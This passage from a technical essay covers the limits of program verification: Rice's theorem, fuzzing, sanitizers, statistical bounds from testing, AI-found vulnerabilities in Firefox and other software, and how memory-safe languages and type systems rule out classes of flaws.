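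**Always giving an answer.** Rice's theorem does not rule out an analysis that sometimes reports "unknown". Abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, replaces exact values with coarse descriptions and runs the program on those. For example, after the length check in `handle_message`, an analyser can record that `len` lies between 0 and 64. That range covers every message that passes the check, and it is enough to show that the copy stays inside the buffer. But coarse descriptions lose information. The expression `len - len` is always 0, but an analyser that records only ranges computes a result between −64 and 64, so it cannot determine whether `buf[len - len]` is a valid position.

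If the analyser treats every "unknown" as a rejection, it becomes sound: it never accepts a program that has the flaw, but it rejects some harmless ones. A complete analyser never rejects a harmless program but may accept a flawed one. Neither property is much use alone, since a tool can be sound by rejecting every program or complete by accepting every program. A sound tool's usefulness in practice depends on how many harmless programs it accepts. Rice's theorem implies that it can't accept all of them, but sets no other limit on the number.

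| Tool | Sound | Complete | Always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an error and for a proof, side by side | yes | yes | no |
| Analysis that rejects whatever it cannot settle | yes | no | yes |
| Tests that stop at a time limit and pass the program if nothing failed | no | yes | yes |

No tool for memory errors can have "yes" in all three columns, and many practical tools have a weaker entry than "yes" under soundness. Bernardi and colleagues describe "soundy" analyses, which are sound except for certain language features that their designers deliberately handle incorrectly so that the tool can cope with large programs. "Sound" also describes the method on paper, and the tool that implements the method has bugs of its own. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) describes a test of six mature analysers on tens of thousands of programs, which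 found soundness or precision problems in four of the analysers. A user who relies on a "sound" verdict therefore also relies on the analyser's code.

Rice's theorem applies to programs with no limit on memory or time. A bounded checker instead examines every run up to a fixed number of steps, or every input up to a fixed length. Within that bound it can be both sound and complete, and it always finishes, given enough time. Its verdict doesn't extend beyond the bound, so a check of all names with up to 64 characters will miss a flaw that appears only when a name has 65.

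### Finite computers

Every real computer has finite memory, so the undecidability of the halting problem does not, strictly speaking, apply to it. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore start from the initial state, follow every possible input from each state, record the states it reaches, and stop when it finds no new ones. This decides whether the program can write out of bounds.

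A program can have far too many states to check one by one. Spring's example, a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary phone, has $256^{3{,}500{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, or about $10^{8{,}428{,}839{,}878}$. Cryptographers regard even the $10^{77}$ or so possible values of 32 bytes as too many to search. A question can therefore be decidable in principle even though no computer will ever finish deciding it by checking every state.

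Spring adds that a network connection gives a program effectively unlimited memory, so the infinite model fits modern software better than a finite one. This is right if the program can store data elsewhere and reliably get it back. It is less convincing for memory safety under attack, where the checker can allow for every possible input byte at each step while the program's own states remain finite in number.

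Cleverer methods than listing the states don't remove the problem in general. According to the essay on verification, checking a finite-state program from its source text is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The essay's example is a program with only true-or-false variables and seven short functions, without loops or recursion. Working out its result requires solving a kind of logic puzzle that becomes intractable as variables are added.

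These results concern the worst case, and a particular program can be much easier to check. The argument that `handle_message` stays inside its buffer was short because it did not require checking messages one at a time. In a similar example from Spring, a loop over one kilobyte of data has $2^{8192}$ possible memory states, but a statement of a few dozen characters can cover all of them. How hard a program is to check depends much more on whether someone can find such a statement than on how much memory the program uses. The prime-number program is an example where no one has found one. According to the essay, Goldbach's conjecture is known to hold for all 32-bit numbers, which settles the 32-bit version of the program, but the 64-bit version was still open, although it too has only finitely many inputs.

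### Checking the text instead of the behaviour

Rice's theorem applies to what programs compute. According to *Programs as Diagrams* (2022), one can get around it by giving up on always getting an answer or by studying properties of the program's text. A language designer can do the latter by choosing a rule that a compiler can check from the text and that is strict enough to exclude the unwanted behaviour.

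Suppose a small language allows a write to a buffer only directly inside an `if` that compares the same index with the buffer's length, and offers no other way of writing to memory. All indices are non-negative, and `buf` again has 64 positions. The compiler rejects the first of these fragments and accepts the second:

```c
n = msg[0] % 64;        /* remainder: always 0 to 63 */
buf[n] = 0;             /* rejected: no comparison   */

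n = msg[0] % 64;
if (n < 64)
    buf[n] = 0;         /* accepted                  */
```

Both fragments are harmless and do the same thing. The compiler rejects the first because it checks only for the comparison and doesn't work out what values a remainder can take. In return, its check takes one pass over the text, always finishes, and never lets an out-of-bounds write through, since each write runs only right after a comparison succeeds. This doesn't contradict the reduction, because the compiler decides whether a program follows the rule. Every program that follows the rule stays in bounds, but many programs that stay in bounds don't follow it.

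Type systems make the same trade. They sort values into kinds, such as numbers and functions, and restrict how a program may combine them. Bernardi and colleagues give the example `fun x -> x x`, a function that applies its argument to itself. A common kind of type system rejects it because `x` would need one type as a function and a different type as that function's argument. But the function is harmless in itself, and applying it to the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, gives back the identity function.

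For out-of-bounds writes, a compiler can add the comparisons so the programmer doesn't have to. It inserts one before every write and makes the program stop if the comparison fails. It can do this to any program in the language, including `t`, without determining whether the original would have overflowed. The new version of `t` stops at the point where the old one would have written past the end of its buffer. The comparisons add some work each time the program runs, and an attacker who can make one fail can still shut the program down.

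## What testing and fuzzing show about the flaws they did not find

A compiler can insert bounds checks, but not checks against most other kinds of flaw, and much C code runs without even the bounds checks. Programmers therefore test their code. In the best-known remark about the limits of testing, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

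In the original text, this is a corollary to an argument about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers, though people usually quote it as a general law. There are $2^{54}$ pairs of such integers, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical multiplications. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed it to get all of them right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

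The argument depends on there being too many inputs to try. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs does prove the function correct. A programmer can also narrow the claim, for example to dates within 10,000 years of today, and a computer can try all of those roughly 7.3 million dates in seconds. At one multiplication per nanosecond, a thousand processor cores could now try all $2^{54}$ pairs of inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier in about five hours, but they would need about $10^{19}$ years for the 64-bit multipliers in today's processors.

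The argument also depends on black-box testing, in which the tester observes only the device's inputs and outputs. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about the program's structure, which leads towards proof. Modern fuzzers use a little information about that structure by recording which parts of the program each input reaches.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The programmer first compiles the program with extra code that records every branch a run takes, and supplies a few sample inputs. The fuzzer then repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times a second:

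1. It picks a stored input and changes it at random, by flipping bits, deleting or repeating bytes, or splicing in part of another input.
2. It runs the program on the result.
3. If the program crashes or hangs, or a sanitizer stops it, the fuzzer saves the input as a witness.
4. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the input to its store. Otherwise it throws the input away.

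A fuzzer can get past some checks in far fewer attempts if it stores the inputs that reach new branches. Suppose a program only processes files that start with the four characters `GIF8`, and checks those characters one at a time. Four random bytes match about once in $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) attempts. But an input that starts with `G` reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the `I`. Each character takes about 256 changes to the byte in that position, so finding all four takes roughly a thousand such changes.

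This fails if the program compares all four characters in a single instruction, because an input with three correct characters then takes the same branch as one with none. Some fuzzers therefore split large comparisons into single bytes, or record the values the program compares and copy them into the input. These methods work less well when the expected value is a checksum or signature calculated from the rest of the file, and developers often switch off such checks in the version they fuzz.

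Someone also has to write the code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the function being tested. This is easy for an image decoder and hard for something like a colour picker that waits for a mouse click. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* calls fuzzing fruitful but acknowledges that it covers the Firefox browser unevenly for this reason.

### What sanitizers catch

A fuzzer can only report a failure if something detects it. Böhme uses the word "oracle" for whatever decides that a run has revealed a bug. A crash is the simplest oracle, and sanitizers supply better ones. AddressSanitizer, the most widely used, keeps a record of which bytes the program may touch. It places a forbidden zone around each buffer and keeps freed memory off limits for a while before the program can use it again. Any access to a forbidden byte stops the program. C and C++ programmers have three other common sanitizers,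 each for a different kind of error:

| Sanitizer | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Accesses just outside a buffer; use of recently freed memory | A write that jumps over the forbidden zone into another buffer; an overflow from one field of a record into the next; use of freed memory that the program has since reused |
| MemorySanitizer | Decisions that depend on memory the program never set | Old data that the program did once set; accesses outside a buffer |
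| ThreadSanitizer | Two threads using the same memory without coordination, when at least one of them writes | Clashes that need a different timing from the one in the test; steps that are properly coordinated but in the wrong order |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Signed numbers that exceed their range, division by zero, invalid shifts | Unsigned numbers that wrap round to zero, which C permits; most memory errors |

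AddressSanitizer slows a program by a factor of about 2, MemorySanitizer by about 3, and ThreadSanitizer by 5 to 15. These three cannot share one build, so a thorough tester fuzzes several builds of the program. Böhme adds that sanitizers sometimes miss errors of the kind they are supposed to find.

All four sanitizers can miss the leak in `handle_message` if the server keeps every incoming message in the same large buffer. The leaked bytes then lie inside that buffer and hold data from an earlier message, only one thread is running, and C allows the copy.

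Programmers can add their own oracles, such as a check that decoding an encoded picture gives back the original. This kind of check can later become a theorem to prove. Sanitizer reports also serve as rewards in AI training.

A fuzzer still has to produce the right input, however good its oracle is. The developers of Suricata, an open-source network intrusion detection program, had fuzzed it for years when a person reading the code found a line that could divide by zero and crash it. Division by zero normally crashes a program even without a sanitizer, so the fuzzers had probably never generated an input that reached that line with a zero divisor.

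### Full coverage and the CGIF flaw

Testers often measure thoroughness by coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that ran at least once, and branch coverage is the share of its decisions' possible outcomes that occurred at least once. A program can score 100% on both and still contain an overflow that no test has triggered:

```c
char buf[64];
int pos = 0;
if (has_title)  pos += 40;
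if (has_author) pos += 40;
buf[pos] = 0;               /* valid positions are 0 to 63 */
```

Two tests, one on a document with only a title and one on a document with only an author, together run every line and take both branches of each `if`. Both write to position 40, which is harmless. Neither test covers a document with both a title and an author, which writes to position 80.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, found a real flaw of this sort in CGIF, a small open-source library that writes GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW. As the encoder processes an image, it builds a dictionary of pixel sequences so it can replace repeated sequences with single codes. The dictionary holds at most 4,096 entries. When the dictionary is full, the encoder writes a "clear" code and starts a new one.

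CGIF sized its output buffer on the assumption that compressed data is never larger than the original. This is nearly always true, but a picture with hardly any repetition doesn't shrink, and the clear codes that reset the compression dictionary add to its length, so the output can overflow the buffer. Anthropic's researchers noted that tests could cover every line and branch of CGIF without revealing this flaw. An ordinary large picture fills the dictionary and triggers a reset, but still compresses enough to fit. Coverage-guided fuzzing doesn't help much either, because the fuzzer discards a picture that takes no new branch, even if its output is slightly longer than the last one's. The model found the flaw by reasoning about how LZW compression works.

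The flaws Anthropic has published since then include a simpler one in NSS, the cryptographic library that Firefox uses. When two computers negotiated an encrypted connection, NSS had room for 22 protocol extensions, and the 23rd overflowed the buffer. Tests that tried each extension separately would have covered the code for all of them without overflowing the buffer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes another flaw, in the code that lays out tables on web pages. A table cell can be set to span all the remaining rows, and if there are more than 65,535, the count no longer fits in its 16 bits. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years, although the test page that triggers it is extremely small.

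### What a clean record says about failure rates

Tests can support a weaker claim than absence, namely that failures are rare. Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from a fixed distribution and the program handles all of them correctly. Let $p$ be the probability that one such input makes the program fail. A clean record then has probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which a clean record would still be at least 5% likely satisfies

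$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after $n$ trials without a failure, $3/n$ is an upper bound on the failure probability with 95% confidence. After a billion clean runs, the bound is $3\times10^{-9}$. This is useful for accidental failures, because if customers' messages resemble the test messages, the owner can expect no more than about three failures per billion messages.

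Now suppose the program contains this line:

```c
if (token == 0x5D1E93B07AC4F826) grant_admin();
```

A random 64-bit token matches with probability $2^{-64}$, or about $5.4\times10^{-20}$. That is more than 50 billion times smaller than the bound, so the program would almost certainly pass a billion runs even with the line in it. To push the bound down to $2^{-64}$, the tester would need about $5.5\times10^{19}$ clean runs, which would take 1.75 million years at a million runs a second.

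The rule of three also assumes independent trials, but a coverage-guided fuzzer's trials aren't independent because it makes new inputs from old ones. Spring asks what anyone should believe about a program after 300 hours of fuzzing have found nothing. He compares the problem with counting the fish in a lake. If an ecologist marks and releases 100 fish, then later catches 100 and finds that 20 are marked, the lake holds about 500. Spring argues that this method doesn't work for fuzzing because the two samples are not independent and testers often can't tell whether two crashing inputs triggered the same flaw.

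Böhme takes a more hopeful view and borrows a different method from ecology. He treats each distinct behaviour of the program, such as each path through its code, as a species, and each input as a sighting. Let $f_1$ be the number of species that the fuzzer has seen exactly once in $n$ inputs. The estimated probability that the next input will show a new species is

$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this estimate for wartime codebreaking. Any of the $n$ inputs could have come last. An input in that position would have shown a new species only if no other input had shown the same one, which is true of exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs. If 10 million inputs have produced 50 paths that occurred only once, the estimate is one new path every 200,000 inputs.

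If the tester counts any failure as its own species, a first failure would be a new species, so $f_1/n$ estimates an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a first failure. A fuzzing team can reasonably use this to decide when to stop. But it is only an estimate, and a fuzzer that keeps adding inputs to its store keeps changing the distribution it samples from, so its earlier results may be a poor guide to later ones.

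Continuing past that point soon takes much more computing power. Böhme and Brandon Falk reported in 2020 on fuzzing campaigns that covered almost 300 open-source programs and used more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. But to find more bugs in the same time, a team has to multiply its machines for each additional bug, perhaps doubling them, because rare flaws differ in rarity by orders of magnitude. If one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in ten million the second and one in a hundred million the third, each successive flaw takes ten times as many inputs to find.

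A long fuzzing campaign gives a defender some reassurance, because an attacker with the same fuzzer and a similar budget can then expect to find very little.

### Attackers choose their inputs

All of these figures describe inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the tester tries the input $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

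$$p=\sum_x D(x)\,F(x).$$

The rule of three bounds this sum. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one $x$ with $F(x)=1$, however small $D(x)$ is. Each test has a $2^{-64}$ chance of triggering the failure, but anyone who reads the line with the 64-bit token can send that token and become an administrator on the first attempt.

Even $p=0$ would not rule out a flaw, because $D$ may assign some inputs zero probability. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that lets an attacker forge the authentication code of a message, but only if the message is longer than 4 gigabytes. Fuzzers usually keep their inputs small so that each run is quick. A fuzzer limited to one-megabyte inputs could run forever without reaching this flaw, while its statistics kept improving.

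Small probabilities protect a program if the attacker also has to guess. Cryptography relies on this. A random 128-bit key is safe because nothing in the code helps anyone find it. The 64-bit token doesn't protect the program once the attacker has a copy, because the program contains the token. A tester's estimate of how rarely a flaw is triggered therefore matters for security only if the attacker can't do better than the tester did, and the obvious way to do better is to read the code. Mozilla's engineers write that the best human researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through the source.

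AI models now search in that way too, and they find many flaws in programs that earlier methods had already searched. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 of them. Most of the candidates still await review, and reviewers take the most serious ones first, so the accuracy rate for reviewed findings is not a reliable estimate for the rest.

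The dashboard doesn't record which tests each project had run before, or how old each flaw is, but it lists two serious flaws in Suricata that were found after years of fuzzing. Both involve the use of freed memory, which AddressSanitizer is designed to detect. An entry for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP gives one of the sanitizer's source files as the location of the overflow, which suggests that the sanitizer detected the error as soon as someone supplied the right input. Mozilla gives ages for some of its flaws. One in Firefox's code for transforming XML documents was 20 years old, and another, in the code for a form element, was 15. Mozilla also lists a flaw in the browser's just-in-time compiler, in code that Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively.

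### Whether flaws run out

If every stronger search finds more flaws, the supply might be endless. Spring believes it is, at least for practical purposes, because of the halting problem and the size of the search. He concedes that an isolated machine with 4 gigabytes of memory has only finitely many vulnerabilities. But even if an excellent verification tool reduced each kilobyte of that memory to one checked statement, by his count there would still be about $10^{1{,}028{,}912}$ possible interactions between statements. He says we must therefore assume that undiscovered flaws remain.

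That last step fails for the same reason as his argument from the halting problem: a search can be too large to finish even when there is nothing to find.

Mozilla's engineers take the opposite position. They wrote in April 2026 that "the defects are finite" and that they expect defenders to be able to find them all. They reason that Firefox is complex but not arbitrarily complex, because people designed it in modules so that they could understand it. They had found no type of flaw that human experts can find but Claude Mythos Preview can't, and the model had found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Attackers have benefited from the gap between what machines find easily and what an expert finds after months of work, and Mozilla expects that advantage to disappear as the gap closes.

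The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Mozilla's engineers have examined only flaws that a person or a model found. Their sample would not include a flaw that neither people nor current models can find.

The counts from Firefox so far are:

| When reported | Model | Security flaws in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 |
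| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

A two-week search found the first 22 flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. The 271 fixes followed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The figure of 81 comes from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested fixes and that Mozilla has begun to distribute updates.

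Mozilla's monthly totals, which include flaws from every source, rose even more sharply. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The earlier totals had mostly measured how well people could search, since Firefox did not become fifteen times worse in a few months. Fuzzing and similar older techniques were still finding flaws too, and accounted for about 37 of the April fixes.

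The drop from 271 to 81 does not show that fewer undiscovered bugs remain. The searches used different models and probably different amounts of computing, and they may have looked at different code. Mozilla directed its own scans at particular files and functions, and acknowledged in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Some of the 81 may also be in code written after April. The unit of counting is uncertain too, since one CVE identifier for Firefox 150 covers 154 separate bugs.

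Much of the disagreement between Spring and Mozilla comes from counting different things. The original `handle_message` has one missing comparison, and an enormous number of messages exploit it. Spring starts from the states a program can reach, although he accepts that a single vulnerability usually corresponds to a set of states, and that testers often treat two crashes as one flaw if one fix would cure both. Mozilla counts fixes. A program whose text no longer changes, judged by a fixed policy under a fixed threat model, needs only finitely many fixes, because in the worst case somebody can replace the whole text. Mozilla is therefore right that the flaws are finite when counted this way, but the same is true of every program. Finiteness doesn't establish Mozilla's more ambitious claim that defenders can find all the flaws.

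Firefox's code also keeps changing. Programmers add code every week, a repair can introduce a new flaw, and a discovery like Spectre can turn harmless code into a vulnerability. The number of flaws falls only if people remove them faster than they add them. Mozilla's engineers see a danger that if AI systems write more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as searchers get better at finding them. They plan to scan each change as it enters the code, which would catch some new flaws before release.

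Better evidence for Mozilla's position would come from several strong searchers working independently on the same frozen version of Firefox. If they kept finding the same flaws, and each further search added fewer new ones, the ecologist's method would suggest that few remained that they could find. The published rounds can't provide this evidence because Mozilla rightly fixed the flaws from each round as quickly as it could, so the next searcher couldn't find them again.

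## Flaws that memory-safe languages and types rule out

Removing memory errors from a program doesn't stop programmers from adding new ones. A memory-safe language prevents these errors in all the code its compiler checks, including code written later. Types can also rule out some other classes of bugs, such as SQL injection.

### Memory safety

Memory safety has a spatial and a temporal part. Spatial safety means that every access through a pointer stays inside the block of memory the pointer was made for. The original `handle_message` fails to ensure this. Temporal safety means that every access happens while the program still holds that block. The usual violation is a use-after-free, in which a program frees a block and later reads or writes it through an old pointer. By then the program may have reused the block, so an attacker who chooses the new contents can control what the program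 reads through the old pointer.

Memory errors can also come from data races, which are conflicts between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) of the kind ThreadSanitizer detects. For example, one thread might check that a length is at most 64, and another might change it to 200 before the copy. The copy then uses a length that the check would have rejected.

Bounds checks provide spatial safety, and their overhead has fallen enough to make them practical in old code. Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* reports that Google has begun to harden its C++ programs by turning on bounds checks in the standard data structures.

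Temporal safety takes more time and memory to enforce. Languages such as Java and Go use a garbage collector, so programmers never free memory themselves. The collector periodically follows pointers from the program's variables, marks every block it reaches and frees the rest. It therefore never frees a block that the program can still use, but it can delay the program at unpredictable moments. Jacobs, in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, calls such delays unacceptable in a phone's modem, which has to respond in real time. Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, lists temporal safety as a remaining gap at Google. He quotes estimates that programs built with Fil-C, a compiler that makes existing C code memory-safe, use up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory.

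Rust achieves temporal safety without a collector. Every value has one owner, which is usually a variable, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of use. Passing a string to a function moves ownership to that function, and the old variable becomes unusable. Code can also borrow a value through a reference, under two rules. No reference may outlive the value, and at any moment a value may have either any number of read-only references or a single writable one. The compiler rejects this use-after-free:

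```rust
let message = String::from("hello");
let view = &message;      // borrow the string
drop(message);            // take ownership and free the string
println!("{view}");       // read the freed memory
```

The last line uses the reference `view`, so the string stays borrowed until then, and the compiler rejects the earlier call that passes the string to `drop`. Swapping the last two lines makes the program compile. An equivalent C program would compile in either order.

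The rule about writable references also prevents data races, because two threads can't both access a value that one of them may change unless they use a lock or something similar. Garbage collection alone doesn't prevent data races. Java programs can contain them, although they never corrupt memory, and in Go a race can break memory safety.

### One proof for every accepted program

Type soundness is the theorem that justifies trusting a compiler's verdict. Let $e$ be a program at some point in its run, together with its memory. Write $e\to e'$ if one step turns $e$ into $e'$, and $\vdash e:\tau$ if the type rules accept $e$ and give it the type $\tau$, such as "number". The language's definition has no step for a forbidden action, such as reading freed memory, so a program about to do one is stuck. Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen gave the proof its standard form in 1994, with two parts:

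- **Progress:** if $\vdash e:\tau$, then $e$ has finished, has stopped with a defined error, or can take a step $e\to e'$.
- **Preservation:** if $\vdash e:\tau$ and $e\to e'$, then $\vdash e':\tau$.

By progress, an accepted program isn't stuck now. By preservation, it is still acceptable after the next step, so progress applies again, and so on for the whole run. With $\mathrm{Viol}$ now meaning that the program tries a forbidden action, this gives

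$$\forall P\;\bigl(\vdash P\ \Rightarrow\ \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)\bigr).$$

The proof covers every program because it goes through the constructs of the language one at a time. For example, the rules accept `if c then a else b` only if `c` is a truth value and `a` and `b` have the same type $\tau$. If `c` still needs computing, the program can take a step in `c`. If `c` is already true or false, the next step leads to `a` or `b`, which both have type $\tau$. This proves both parts for every `if`. A million-line program combines the same constructs as a short one, so its programmers don't need a new proof and only have to run the compiler.

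Because of Rice's theorem, the rules also reject some harmless programs. Rust won't let a program hold writable references to `v[0]` and `v[1]` at the same time, because its checker doesn't compare the two index values. The soundness theorem applies to a mathematical model of the checked language, so it doesn't cover a faulty compiler or Rust's `unsafe` blocks, where programmers can bypass some of the checks.

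### Types against other bug classes

A type can record where a piece of text came from. SQL injection is possible when a program builds a database command by joining text:

```text
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

If a visitor enters `' OR 'a'='a` as a name, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns everybody's orders. A parameterised query sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command. But if the query function accepts any text as the command, a programmer can still join the name into it. A dedicated query type prevents this if programmers can create its values only from constants in the source code and from other values of that type. The type then guarantees that the programmers wrote every character of the command, but not that the command returns only orders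 this customer may see.

Browsers offer a related defence against script injection, in which an attacker's text runs as code in someone else's web page. Scripts often insert text into a page by assigning it to a property called `innerHTML`, and text from a stranger's comment may contain commands. When a site switches on Trusted Types, the browser rejects ordinary text there and in similar places while the page runs. Only functions that the site has registered as policies can create the special values it accepts, such as `TrustedHTML`. The type shows only that the text went through a policy, which may have returned it unchanged. Reviewers therefore still have to read the policies, but they no longer have to trace the text at every place that inserts it. Google (2024) reports that Safe Coding, its wider programme of such restrictions, has been remarkably successful at eliminating script injection,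 but gives no figures.

Capability types apply the idea to permissions. In Rust, an interface that prevents Temporal Server's confusion of two namespace fields could look like this:

```rust
pub struct WritePermit { namespace: Namespace }  // private field

pub fn authorise(user: &User, ns: Namespace) -> Option<WritePermit> { ... }
pub fn delete_workflow(permit: &WritePermit, id: WorkflowId) { ... }
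```

Code outside this module can't create a `WritePermit` itself, because the field is private. It has to call `authorise`, which returns either a permit or nothing. If `delete_workflow` takes the namespace from the permit, it can act only on the namespace the server checked. The type guarantees that the check ran and succeeded for that namespace, but not that the rule inside `authorise` is right or that the user still has permission when the deletion runs.

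### The evidence from Android

Around 2019, Android's developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Google's counts cover the flaws in Android's security bulletin, which includes critical and high-severity flaws that outside researchers or Google's staff reported. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google's 2024 post and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

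| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

The share of memory-safety flaws fell partly because other flaws became more common. Dividing the counts by the shares gives about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and about 150 in 2022, while the total stayed at roughly 20 a month. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell by more than 60% over the same period. In 2022 they made up 36% of the flaws in the bulletin but 86% of the critical ones.

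Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, but its memory-safety vulnerabilities had declined rapidly, which Google attributes to the ageing of that code. Once programmers stop adding memory errors, the old ones are gradually found and fixed. If people find flaws at a steady rate and a flaw survives for $\lambda$ years on average, the fraction left after $t$ years is $e^{-t/\lambda}$. In Android and Chromium, $\lambda$ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has about $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times fewer flaws per line than new code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found a longer average of around four years across 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, which lowers the factor to about 3.4.

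These averages include only flaws that somebody found. Alexopoulos and colleagues note earlier evidence that a falling rate of discovery may mean people are searching less. The old flaws that AI models found in Firefox in 2026 also suggest that the averages leave out many longer-lived flaws. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that Android's November 2026 update fixed 216 flaws, about ten times the earlier monthly figure, although the two counts may not cover the same components. The worst was a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a copyright date of 2017. Google expects the remaining memory errors to be in this kind of code, but they may be disappearing more slowly than its model assumes.

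Google was also improving its C and C++ code during these years, with more fuzzing and with memory allocators that make errors harder to exploit. It argues that these measures can't explain most of the change, because other projects adopted them without a similar shift in the kinds of flaws they had. The comparison is sensible, but Google doesn't name the projects.

In a more direct 2025 comparison of flaw density, Vander Stoep counts one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The flaw was a buffer overflow in `unsafe` code in the image library CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before release.

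Chance alone can't explain the gap, even with a sample of only one flaw. If flaws occur independently, a count of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of up to 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

Some of the difference arises because the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If a typical line is two years old and a flaw lasts 2.5 to four years on average, people would have found 40% to 55% of the flaws, so age accounts for a factor of about two.

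The choice of projects may matter more. In 2022 Google reported a similar density, more than one flaw per thousand lines, for many of Android's C and C++ components, such as media and Bluetooth. These components handle untrusted data and attract researchers, so C++ code that is less exposed and less studied might have a much lower density. However, Android also uses Rust in exposed components, including its key storage and its ultra-wideband radio software.

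Review practice could explain another part of the gap in flaw density, since `unsafe` blocks receive extra scrutiny and much of the old C++ probably went through weaker reviews and tests. To measure the development process, Vander Stoep compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers. Medium and large Rust changes were rolled back about a quarter as often, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. He does not make the same adjustments when he compares flaw density.

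Even if age, project choice and review each accounted for a threefold difference, Rust's flaw density would still be nearly 200 times lower. The claim that the language itself makes a large difference is therefore better supported than the claim of a thousandfold improvement.

Where Rust's memory errors occur is better evidence that the language reduces them. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites studies of known vulnerabilities which found that every memory-safety flaw since the first stable Rust compiler involved `unsafe` code. Type soundness predicts this pattern. Younger code, more stable projects or better reviewers would have reduced the number of flaws without confining them to code the compiler doesn't fully check.

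### What safe code can still get wrong

*Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) puts the number of known vulnerabilities in public Rust code at more than 900. Misuse of `unsafe` blocks is one cause, but a program can have serious flaws without containing any. The Heartbleed-style leak from `handle_message`, for example, survives translation into safe Rust:

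```rust
fn text(buf: &[u8; 256]) -> &[u8] {
    let len = buf[0] as usize;    // 0 to 255
    &buf[1..1 + len]              // always inside buf
}
```

If a server reuses one buffer for every message, a message with a stated length of 60 bytes but no content can make the server echo part of an earlier message, even in a memory-safe language. No bounds check fails, because the server never reads outside the buffer. Preventing the leak requires comparing the stated length with the number of bytes that arrived, and memory safety doesn't require that comparison.

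Memory-safe languages also don't stop broken access control unless someone has designed a type for it. Log4J's dangerous loading feature, for instance, was written in memory-safe Java. Safe code can also loop forever or use up all the machine's memory, so an attacker may still shut a service down. Ordinary types don't stop a programmer from encrypting two messages with the same single-use number. Safe code can also reveal a secret through the time it takes to run.

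Rebert notes that rewriting a just-in-time compiler such as V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not eliminate all its memory errors. A just-in-time compiler generates machine instructions while it runs, and Rust's compiler can't check them in advance.

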